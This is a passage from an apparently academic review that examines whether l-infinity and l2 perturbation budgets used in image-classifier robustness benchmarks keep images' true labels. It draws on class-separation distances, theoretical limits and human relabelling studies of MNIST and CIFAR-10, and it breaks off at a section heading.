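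Fawzi and colleagues reached the same verdicts that a threshold of κ/5 would give. They call the linear digit classifier highly non-robust and all the photograph classifiers not robust, on the grounds that the average perturbation is much smaller than κ. These verdicts may well be right, since they also found the perturbation of the digit hardly perceptible. But the linear digit classifier passes their own threshold, because its value of 0.08 is above the required 0.072.

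The same factor decides whether their theory can show, without an attack, that a classifier is not robust. They prove that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its average minimal perturbation is at most half the distance between the average images of the two classes. This limit is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. Both limits are above κ/10, so the theorem cannot show that such a classifier is not robust at that threshold. It can at κ/5, because both limits are below that value, though the limit for the digits is only just below it.

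The verdicts also come from comparing two averages, while robustness is defined for each image separately. A classifier with an average minimal perturbation slightly above η may still fail on many images. The search for a minimal perturbation gives only an upper bound, so the true averages could be lower than those in the table.

For some classifiers, the choice of factor hardly matters. Fawzi and colleagues found that perturbations averaging only 0.003 of the image's norm changed the outputs of two large ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They do not report κ for ImageNet, but it would have to be below 0.06 for these networks to pass even with a threshold of κ/20.

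### Half the smallest distance

Some pairs of images can be very close together even when the average distance is large. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) instead measured the smallest l-infinity distance between any two images with different labels. They call a dataset r-separated if this distance is at least 2r. They measured it for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes taken from ImageNet).

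| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half of it | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

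The limit is half the distance between the classes because either image can be perturbed. Suppose a 3 and an 8 are 0.8 apart in l-infinity. The image halfway between them is 0.4 from each. If the budget is larger than 0.4, an attacker can turn either digit into this halfway image, and any class a classifier assigns to it is wrong for at least one of the two originals. Likewise, if the threshold η were larger than 0.4, the halfway image would lie in the valid regions of both digits and would need two true classes. So no single threshold for a correctly labelled dataset can be larger than half the smallest distance between its classes.

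Below that limit, a robust classifier always exists. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and give each image the class of the nearest image in the dataset. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its original and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier's answer cannot change. Yang and colleagues prove this for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it holds for l2 as well.

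Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, show that a simple neural network can do the same thing. Each unit in its hidden layer stores one image from the dataset and computes the l-infinity distance from the input to that image. The network is provably robust on every stored image, but it is little more than a lookup table. On CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, trained networks of this type had a proven robust accuracy of only 33.30% with the earlier training method and 40.06% with the paper's new one.

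The size of the margin depends on the budget. Yang and colleagues describe the distances between classes as three to seven times the typical budgets, but they did not halve the distances, and they used a budget of 0.1 for MNIST. Zhang and colleagues compare the halved distance of 0.369 with the customary budget of 0.3 and call it much greater, although it is only 23% larger. Half the distance is 3.4 times the customary budget for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times for SVHN.

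The smallest distance also depends on a few images. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of one photograph, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was a noisy image with a clearly wrong label. With the two copies included, the smallest distance is zero, and so is the largest permissible threshold. Yang and colleagues removed similar duplicates from Restricted ImageNet, pairs with one copy labelled "cat" and the other "dog". These errors would have little effect on an average such as κ, but a correctly labelled pair that really is close would have just as little effect.

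### Digits and photographs in both norms

Risse and colleagues removed duplicates and corrupted images, then measured the smallest distances in both l2 and l-infinity. They used 10,000 images from most datasets and about 98,000 from Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the l2 distance divided by √d, which is the root mean square change per value.

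| Dataset | Smallest l-infinity distance | Smallest l2 distance | l2 distance divided by √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 0.108 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 0.065 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 5.24 | 0.047 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.016 |

The digits are more than three times as far apart as the CIFAR-10 photographs in l-infinity, but slightly closer together in l2. However, a digit has only a quarter as many values as a photograph, and if we divide the l2 distances by √d to correct for this, the digits are 1.7 times as far apart.

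Half the smallest l2 distance between classes is 1.5 for MNIST and 1.8 for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow's l2 perturbation size of 3.96 is therefore much too large as a threshold for all digits. It is larger than even the full distance of 3.03, so for at least one pair of digits from different classes, the region around each contains the other. An l-infinity threshold of 0.3 is within half the smallest l-infinity distance between classes.

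These distances also let us compare the norms by volume. The largest l-infinity cube that the digit distances allow has η = 0.44, and the l2 ball of the same volume has a radius of 6.0, four times the allowed 1.5. For CIFAR-10, the cube has η = 0.135 and the equivalent ball has a radius of 3.6, twice the allowed 1.8. By this measure, l-infinity is the better norm for both datasets, especially for digits. But the comparison uses only distances between images in the dataset, and the pale grey sports balls showed that a class change can consist of small differences in many pixels.

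Risse and colleagues conclude that the threshold must suit the dataset. An l-infinity threshold of 0.3 seems reasonable to them for MNIST but is impossible for the traffic signs, whose smallest l-infinity distance is 0.07. Half the smallest l2 distance between traffic signs is 0.45, so even the usual l2 threshold for CIFAR-10 would be too large, although the images have the same format. Dark photographs may be part of the reason, because darkening two images brings them closer together without changing what they show.

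They also write that classifiers for CIFAR-10 must trade accuracy against robustness once perturbations reach about 0.25. By the argument about halfway images, this trade-off starts at half the smallest distance between classes, or about 0.135, where it affects only the closest pair. It becomes common at around 0.24, half the average distance of 0.479 that Yang and colleagues found between a CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest one of another class.

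### What the distance measures

A large distance between classes of photographs may not mean that the classes look different. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the average l-infinity distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476, almost the same as the 0.479 for the real labels. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but half of 0.125 is still about twice the usual budget of 8/255.

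CIFAR-10 would therefore pass the separation test even with meaningless labels. Yang and colleagues emphasise the change in the smallest distances, which shows that the closest pairs tend to share a class. But the averages suggest that most of the separation arises simply because any two different photographs are likely to differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values.

For digits, random labels reduced the average distance between classes from 0.990 to 0.902 and the smallest from 0.737 to 0.231. A threshold of 0.3 is less than half the smallest distance with the real labels (about 0.369) but more than half of it with random labels (about 0.116), so the real labels do matter at this threshold. But even with random labels, the average distance is close to the full pixel range, as we would expect of near-binary images.

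Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, object to the separation argument from another direction. Images of different classes can be well separated while a new image is still closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of the right one. They tested a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image in l-infinity. It misclassified 21% of MNIST test digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 test photographs, when guessing would misclassify 90%. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but their discussion treats them as error rates, which is also far more plausible.)

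This is the classifier that the halfway argument proves robust on its stored images. Contrary to Yang and colleagues, Park and colleagues conclude that a conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixel values. Their experiment does not establish this, because another classifier could use the pixels better. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached robust accuracies above 99.8% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so networks can at least represent a robust solution for those images. But the experiment by Park and colleagues does show that l-infinity distance is a very poor guide to what a photograph contains, and a threshold set from such distances has the same problem.

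The distance also depends on the choice of classes. Park and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.067 between training images in CIFAR-100, which has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Half of this is 0.034, barely above 8/255 (about 0.031).

### Images missing from the dataset

Even a perfectly measured distance gives only an upper limit on the threshold. Suppose an image is a single grey pixel, people call it "dark" below 0.3 and "light" above, and a dataset contains one pixel of 0.1 and one of 0.9. The distance between the classes is 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. But a region of radius 0.4 around the dark pixel reaches up to 0.5, so it includes pixels between 0.3 and 0.5, which people would call light. The measured distance doesn't reflect this because the dataset contains no pixels in that range.

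Adding images to a dataset can shrink the smallest distance between classes but can't increase it. With 10,000 digits, Risse and colleagues measured 0.88, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.737 in the full training set of 60,000. For CIFAR-10, the figure fell from 0.27 with 10,000 images to 0.212 with 50,000. The average κ has the same weakness. It would tend to fall for a given task as the dataset grew, because each image would have closer neighbours, even though people's labels for the original images would stay the same.

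Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to every image that could occur and that they measured only the images in the datasets. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That is a good answer to their question of whether high accuracy and high robustness are both possible on test data, but it helps less with the validity of a region, which has to hold for every image inside it, including one that an attacker draws. Jacobsen and colleagues found that people relabel some constructed digits within 0.3 of the original, well inside the limit of 0.369.

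A margin such as the factor of 10 in κ/10 allows for these missing images. This factor is probably cautious for many images, but the margin needed depends on where people's labels change between the sampled images, which can't be determined from the distances between them.

### A limit that applies to every classifier

We can also count all the images that a format can store, instead of measuring distances in a dataset. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider every possible image with n × n pixels, h colour channels and b bits per value. A classifier divides these images into classes. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images, so at most one non-empty class can be uninteresting.

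They prove that, for any classifier, any interesting class and any c > 0, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images in the class keep their class under every perturbation of l_p size up to

(2 + c√h × n)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

The same limit without the exponent applies to the number of values changed. A second theorem takes bit depth into account. For p ≥ 2, fewer than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of the images withstand every perturbation of size up to

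(c + 2n√h / 2^b)^(2/p).

The proof of the first theorem treats images as points in a network and connects two images if they differ in exactly one value. In such a network, any set of at most half the points grows quickly when its neighbours are added, then their neighbours, and so on. If a large part of a class could withstand k changed values, every image within k steps of that part would also belong to the class. For k of about n√h, this would make the class larger than it is, which is a contradiction.

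The next table applies both formulas, with c chosen so that fewer than 2.2% of the images in a class can be robust at the sizes shown.

| Image format | Values changed | l2 size, 1 bit per value | l2 size, 8 bits | l2 size, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 44 of 784 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 85 of 3,072 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 583 of 150,528 | 24.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

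As images get larger, the share of values an attacker needs to change approaches zero. With many bits per value, the l2 limit hardly depends on image size, while the typical l2 distance between two random images grows in proportion to n.

A classifier that Dai and Gifford use elsewhere in their proofs helps to explain the effect of bit depth. It adds up all the pixel values and checks whether the total is more than half the maximum. Suppose the total for a 28 × 28 image is 14 short of half the maximum. If every pixel must be 0 or 1, the attacker has to change 14 pixels from 0 to 1, and the perturbation has an l2 norm of √14, or about 3.7. With fine shades of grey, the attacker can raise all 784 pixels by 1/56 each (if none is too close to white), and the l2 norm is only 0.5.

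The theorems place no useful limit on l-infinity thresholds. As p grows, both exponents approach zero and both sizes approach 1, the whole range of a pixel. Thresholds above 0.5 are already ruled out, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

Dai and Gifford argue that the result also covers human labels. They imagine a person in a room who labels each image shown on a monitor or leaves it unlabelled. A program stores the first answer and repeats it if the image returns, so each image has exactly one class. The person would probably leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled, because most look like random static. If so, the labelled images together form an interesting class, and a small perturbation can remove the label from most of them. They connect this with line drawings, which add a recognisable object to a picture by changing few pixels.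 They note that line drawings can still be large in l2, and they find the l2 result for high bit depths harder to interpret.

The argument is valid for this definition of a class, but "most images" has an unusual meaning here. The class of 4s, for example, includes every image that a person would still read as a 4. Each clean 4 has an enormous number of noisy versions, and the number grows steeply with the amount of noise, just as most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Most images in the class are therefore probably barely legible 4s, so it is unsurprising that a modest further change makes them unreadable. The clean digits in MNIST are a vanishingly small part of the class and could all be among the 2.2% that the theorem does not cover.

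The theorem therefore rules out an l2 threshold of 3.2 or more that holds for most of the images people would call a 4, including those that look like nothing in a dataset. It doesn't contradict a threshold above 3.2 for clean digits. Goodfellow's class change at 3.96 and the distance of 3.03 between two real digits are much better evidence against that threshold.

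## Whether people still give the image its original label

The distances between classes can show that a threshold is too large, but they cover only the images in the dataset. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a set of lecture slides, describes norms as a way of "propagating labels", meaning that images near an original are given its label. Researchers can test this by showing images from the region where the label is assumed to hold to people who have not seen the originals, and recording the labels they give.

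If people give a different label to even one perturbed image within the threshold, the threshold is too large for that original. Finding images that keep their label doesn't prove that the threshold is small enough, because nobody can test every image within it. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the usual l-infinity threshold of 8/255 allows up to 17^3072 different images. The result therefore depends on how hard researchers search for an image that people relabel.

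### Ordinary attacks and images made to mislead people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies, each on a different norm. The studies had 299 participants according to the workshop paper's abstract, but 399 according to a version from July 2018, with 201 in the study of l0 (the number of changed pixels) and 99 in each of the others.

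Each participant saw 25 images of one kind and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images produced by an ordinary attack on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. A third saw images with perturbations of similar size, designed to mislead people as well as the network.

For the digits, a team member made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, the team used an attack together with structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look. They kept this score high for the ordinary attack and low for the misleading images. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

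| Dataset | Norm and size | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The edited digits had plainly become other digits. The majority answer was wrong for every one of them, and people rated their confidence in their answers at 4.19 out of 5, nearly as high as for the unaltered digits. For the misleading photographs, confidence fell to about 3, so many of them had probably become hard to recognise without turning into something else. Lowering a similarity score doesn't target a particular class, and a targeted search might have misled people more often.

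A perturbation of at most 0.1 per value has an l2 norm of at most 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, so every image in the l-infinity study also lay within the l2 limit of 6. The l2 region therefore contains images that mislead people at least as often as the l-infinity images did. In the last two rows, 57% is higher than 36% only because the l2 attack did not find these images, so the two rows are not a comparison of the norms.

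The study also provides little evidence about the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds. Its l2 threshold of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and its l-infinity threshold of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people. They describe their thresholds as ones used in earlier work, but they found no published upper limit for imperceptible l2 changes and chose 6 by experiment. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose preprocessing had put the pixel values on a different scale, so 0.1 may not represent the same amount of change in both papers.

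### Moving a digit towards another class

Researchers can test this on images of digits at the customary threshold. Jacobsen and colleagues and then Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images changed so that people give them a new label but the classifier's answer stays the same. Their search for these images does not use a classifier. Because human labels are expensive, they had people label one set of images and then ran many classifiers on that set.

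The l-infinity search starts with a test digit and a class to move it towards, which for a 1 is always 7 or 4. The program takes the training images of that class and makes many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it slightly, or resizing it by up to 50%. It picks the version closest to the test digit, so that the strokes overlap as much as possible. Then it moves every pixel of the test digit towards the corresponding pixel of that version, by at most the full budget.

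With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.3 where the new digit has ink, and a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.7 where the new digit has none. Where the two images differ by less than 0.3, the pixel takes the new digit's value.

A second search limits the number of changed pixels. It finds the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters, because often only one cluster matters. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, requires erasing the left side of the loops, while other differences only reflect how two people write. The program tries different combinations of clusters and uses a generative model, a network trained to produce digits, to find the result most like the new class. The successful images had 25.9 changed pixels on average.

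Tramèr and colleagues had forty people label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new one. All raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so disagreement about the altered ones comes from the alterations. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit.

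| Limit on the change | Labels changed by the automatic search | Labels changed by hand editing |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l0, smallest change found | 55% | not reported |

The 21% may overstate the number of clear changes. For what appears to be the same set of images, Jacobsen and colleagues report that the most common answer changed for 21 of 100 digits. Under the stricter 70% rule, only 14 digits had a new label, 74 kept the old one, and the raters reached no agreement on the other 12.

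Either count shows that a threshold of 0.3 is too large for some MNIST digits. But about three quarters of the digits kept their label at 0.3 even when someone edited them by hand to change it. These experiments did not test budgets below 0.3, so they don't show whether 0.1 or 0.2 is safe.

### Reading faint strokes

These results seem to conflict with the rounding argument. On a binary digit, rounding at 0.5 removes every perturbation of 0.4, yet people relabelled 88% of the hand-edited digits at that size.

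Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 deletes an added stroke of brightness 0.4, but people can easily see that stroke on a black background because they recognise strokes by their contrast with the surroundings. If the stroke completes the shape of another digit, people read that digit.

Contrast may also explain why the hand-edited images became so much more convincing between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3, an added stroke is less than half as bright as a dimmed original one. At 0.4, it is two thirds as bright (0.4 compared with 0.6).

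People would probably recover the original digits if they were told to ignore everything darker than mid-grey. That may be the right instruction for some tasks, for example when a scanner is known to leave faint marks. But the threshold then depends on a rule for reading digits that someone has to justify from the task, rather than on how people ordinarily label the images.

### Classifiers that keep the old answer

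Tramèr and colleagues next ran classifiers on the digits from the automatic l-infinity search that people had relabelled. The table compares the usual robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct, with the share of these digits that the classifier labelled as the raters did. ABS and Binary ABS are the digit classifiers from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*.

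| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two classifiers with high robust accuracy at 0.3 agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits. Agreement is mostly higher at 0.4 because the larger changes are more likely to alter a classifier's answer, even if the classifier was trained to ignore smaller ones.

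These percentages come from few images. There were 21 relabelled digits at 0.3, so the undefended classifier's 33% is seven digits. In the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended classifier agreed with people on none of the l-infinity images either. The claim that robust training makes this kind of error more common therefore needs other support.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network's labels matched people's labels on relabelled digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 matched less often than the undefended one. Networks trained at 0.2 gained almost no robustness to ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet they did worse than the undefended network on relabelled digits with changes of that size. Training with a correct threshold can therefore still make a network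 insensitive to some changes that matter to people.

### Why a proof of robustness can guarantee an error

The consequence of a wrong threshold is easier to see with certified classifiers. These come with a proof that, for at least some images, no perturbation within the threshold changes the predicted label. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of the image x, leaving aside perturbed images in which people can't recognise any class. Suppose a classifier labels x correctly and provably gives the same label under every perturbation of size up to ε. If ε is larger than ε*(x), some image z within that range has a different true class. The classifier gives z the same label as x, so it is wrong about z. This error follows from the proof being correct, so a better proof can't remove it.

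*Towards stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks* (2019) presents a digit network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under l-infinity perturbations of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automatic examples at this budget, including those that had not changed people's labels. The network gave 96% of them the original label, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (their introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

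These figures are almost exactly what the argument predicts. People kept the original label for 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the hand-edited ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would agree with them at those same rates.

The proof and the hand-edited digits also give a rough upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy, judged by human labels. If the network keeps the correct original label throughout the region for 87% of digits, and people relabel some image in the same region for 88% of digits, then both are true of at least 75% of digits (87 + 88 − 100). The network is wrong about the relabeled image for each of these digits, so its worst-case accuracy is at most about 25%. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, but even a considerably lower share would put the limit far below the proven 87%. At 0.3, the same calculation for the adversarially trained network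 uses 92% and 26%, which gives a limit of about 82%, provided that stronger attacks would not lower the 92%.

Classifiers like this can still do well on ordinary test digits because the datasets do not contain the images they would misclassify. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly binary, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the ones they altered. They give the number of bright pixels as an example of a misleading clue. It is a poor guide to whether a drawing in general is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and an l-infinity perturbation of 0.4 can hardly change it.

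They also prove the point for an artificial task. Each input has a first value of +0.5 or −0.5, and people would read its class from the sign of that value. A second value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class almost always in the dataset, but hardly more often than chance outside it. A classifier that uses only the second value is nearly always right on the dataset and withstands l-infinity changes of up to 0.99. But changing the first value by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's output. The usual test would still rank this classifier above one that uses the first value, because its robust accuracy is higher.

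Training on shifted and rotated digits makes such clues less useful. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks this way, high robust accuracy at large budgets was harder to reach, as it should be, and the networks' labels matched people's more often. Networks trained with large budgets still did worse on relabelled digits than an undefended network did.

### Why a smaller threshold leaves other errors

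A budget below ε*(x) avoids this guaranteed error, but the classifier can still misclassify images that have the same true class as x and lie outside the region.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an l2 perturbation of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise with the same l2 norm was barely visible, so no l2 threshold can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple. These perturbations are several times larger than an ImageNet budget scaled up from the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so they are an argument against relying on the l2 norm, not against that budget. Photographs with small objects are the hardest case because covering a small object takes only a small l2 change.

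Under an ideal measure of distance, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. With one, it would be possible to label every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would provide such a measure, with distance 0 between images it puts in the same class and 1 between all others. A norm can therefore separate classes only approximately, whatever the threshold.

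### Photographs at the standard budget

The only evidence Tramèr and colleagues could cite of people relabelling CIFAR-10 images was at l-infinity sizes well above 8/255, such as the 0.1 used by Sharif and colleagues. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual limit of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

The research team first trained a network that set a new record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.71% at 8/255, up from 71.07%. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its ranking. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs under attack, including those it already misclassified without the attack. Three members of the team then labelled these 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and rating their confidence as high or low. GPT-4,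 OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, which can process images, labelled them too. Afterwards, the three people labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images.

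Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Some photographs had acquired features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

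The paper's summary gives a larger figure, that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. This figure comes from average human accuracy, not from the rule for validity. If people labeled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, an error rate of about 9.5%. But people also mislabeled some of the unaltered photographs, which are small and often blurred. At the accuracies above, about 3 of the 9.5 percentage points would remain without any attack. The count of 727 may also include some photographs that people mislabel even when unaltered, since the rule applies only to the attacked versions.

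The study is small, and its labellers knew they were looking at attacked images. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and nobody searched for changes that would mislead people. On digits, hand editing at 0.4 more than doubled the share of changed labels compared with the automatic search. The share of CIFAR-10 photographs that people would relabel after some change within 8/255 could therefore be well above 7%.

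Whether people keep the original label also depends on how robust the attacked network is. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) in which small l2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs misled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to be robust. Tiny changes that mean nothing to people are enough to fool an undefended network, but an attack on a robust network often has to change features that people also use. A threshold that seemed safe in tests of weak networks may therefore be too large for more robust ones.

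### The ceiling on robust accuracy

A classifier that labels every image as people do can still fail the benchmark. If a perturbation within the budget turns a photograph of a horse into an image that people call a dog, the classifier also labels it a dog, and the benchmark counts a failure. Its robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than the share of test photographs without such a perturbation. If the 727 invalid images are a fair estimate, this limit is about 93%. The average human accuracy gives a limit of about 90%.

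Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure without using human labels. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic photographs. The agreement is suggestive but could be partly a coincidence, because their figure is extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained and the other is based on three people's labels. They also estimate that reaching this accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or thousands of years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

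The ceiling applies only to classifiers that agree with people. The CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that a classifier could keep the original label for every allowed perturbation of every image, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images nearly did. But a classifier that scored 99% on CIFAR-10 at this budget would have to disagree with people about some perturbed images, for example by labeling an image a horse when people see a dog.

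The same problem can arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph labelled "horse" that, after the weaker attack used in adversarial training, looks like either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training still trains the network to label it "horse".

### Ranking classifiers despite relabelled images

A benchmark may not need a threshold that is correct for every image. If most attacked images keep their true class, the classifier with fewer failures is probably the better one. The results for ordinary attacks in the study by Sharif and colleagues support this. People labelled attacked digits as accurately as unaltered ones, and for photographs at an l2 size of 6, the difference of four percentage points was not statistically significant. Sharif and colleagues warn against concluding that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were perceptible. They argue that the thresholds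 permit misleading images, whether or not a given attack produces them.

This defence is reasonable when classifiers are far apart. An undefended CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy near zero is clearly less robust than one at 70%, however 7% of the images are scored. The defence is weaker near the top of a ranking. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by less than 3 percentage points, while the invalid images make up more than 7% of the test set. If two networks classify those images differently, the one whose labels match people's loses points, and the ranking could be wrong. On MNIST at a threshold of 0.3, where people relabelled about a quarter of the hand-edited digits, a lead of a few points at accuracies above 90% may reflect insensitivity to real changes of class.

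### Removing the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark any photograph that an attack has made invalid. Without these 727 images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Estimated human accuracy, which again assumes that people would be right whenever the network is, rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so the invalid images explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but they don't explain why the network has lower accuracy than people.

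The removal is harder to apply to other networks. All 727 images come from this network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on a second network would produce different images. Some of the removed photographs might stay clear under that attack, and some of those kept might become unrecognisable. To be fair to both networks, people would have to label the failures of each, or the benchmark would have to drop every photograph that any attack had made invalid. The second option would make the benchmark easier over time, because it would remove the photographs closest to a change of class.

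### Setting a budget for each image

A benchmark could give an image a smaller threshold instead of removing it. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, because their misleading images came from applying the same threshold to every image. Jacobsen and colleagues also doubt that one threshold can suit a whole dataset, because they found that some pairs of digit classes were easier to turn into each other than others.

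The hand-edited digits show roughly how much the thresholds would vary. At 0.3, the editor could change the label of 26% of the digits, so these need a threshold below 0.3. At 0.4, the editor could change the label of 88%, which suggests that the limit for most digits lies between 0.3 and 0.4. The remaining 12% might tolerate more. A common threshold low enough for the digits whose labels are easiest to change would exclude many harmless changes to the others.

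The ideal threshold for an image x is just below ε*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class, but a search can only find an upper limit for ε*(x). If an editor changes a digit's label with a perturbation of 0.35, the threshold must be below 0.35, and a more skilful editor might need only 0.25. Sharif and colleagues note that without a principled automatic method, people may have to examine every image.

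Tramèr and colleagues point to a way to automate part of this work for photographs. Earlier research used a somewhat robust network to produce l-infinity changes of up to 32/255 that gradually turn a CIFAR-10 photograph into another class. Such a network could generate these changes for each photograph, and people could report the size at which their label changes. People would have to make this judgement because the definition of the valid region doesn't allow the threshold to depend on a classifier's predictions.

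Even a perfect budget for each image would apply equally in every direction. If the smallest perturbation that changes a digit's class is an extra stroke with an l-infinity size of 0.3, the budget must also stay below 0.3 for an even grey haze, although people could read the digit through a thicker haze.

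## Whether people notice the perturbation

A threshold low enough to keep the perturbation invisible is stricter than one that only preserves the image's true class, and researchers don't need the stricter threshold to find a classifier's errors. Visibility matters when a person inspects the image and might reject it or become suspicious.

### When someone inspects the image

In the ballot attack that Kamal and colleagues studied, the attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's blank bubbles so that a classifier counts them as filled. Voters look at the ballot before the classifier processes it, and the attack fails if they think someone has already marked it or tampered with it. They normally have no clean copy for comparison, so the noise can be visible as long as it doesn't look suspicious.

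For detectors of AI-generated images, the only limit on a perturbation may be how visible it is. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a test set of 216,000 perturbed images for them, with l-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The correct label depends on where an image came from, and *RAID* notes that people can no longer reliably tell AI-generated images from real ones, so human labels can't supply a threshold. Someone who spreads a fake photograph still has to keep it convincing, but viewers may attribute some visible grain to poor image quality.

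If a program sorts images that nobody looks at, visibility doesn't limit the attacker at all.

### Early estimates by eye

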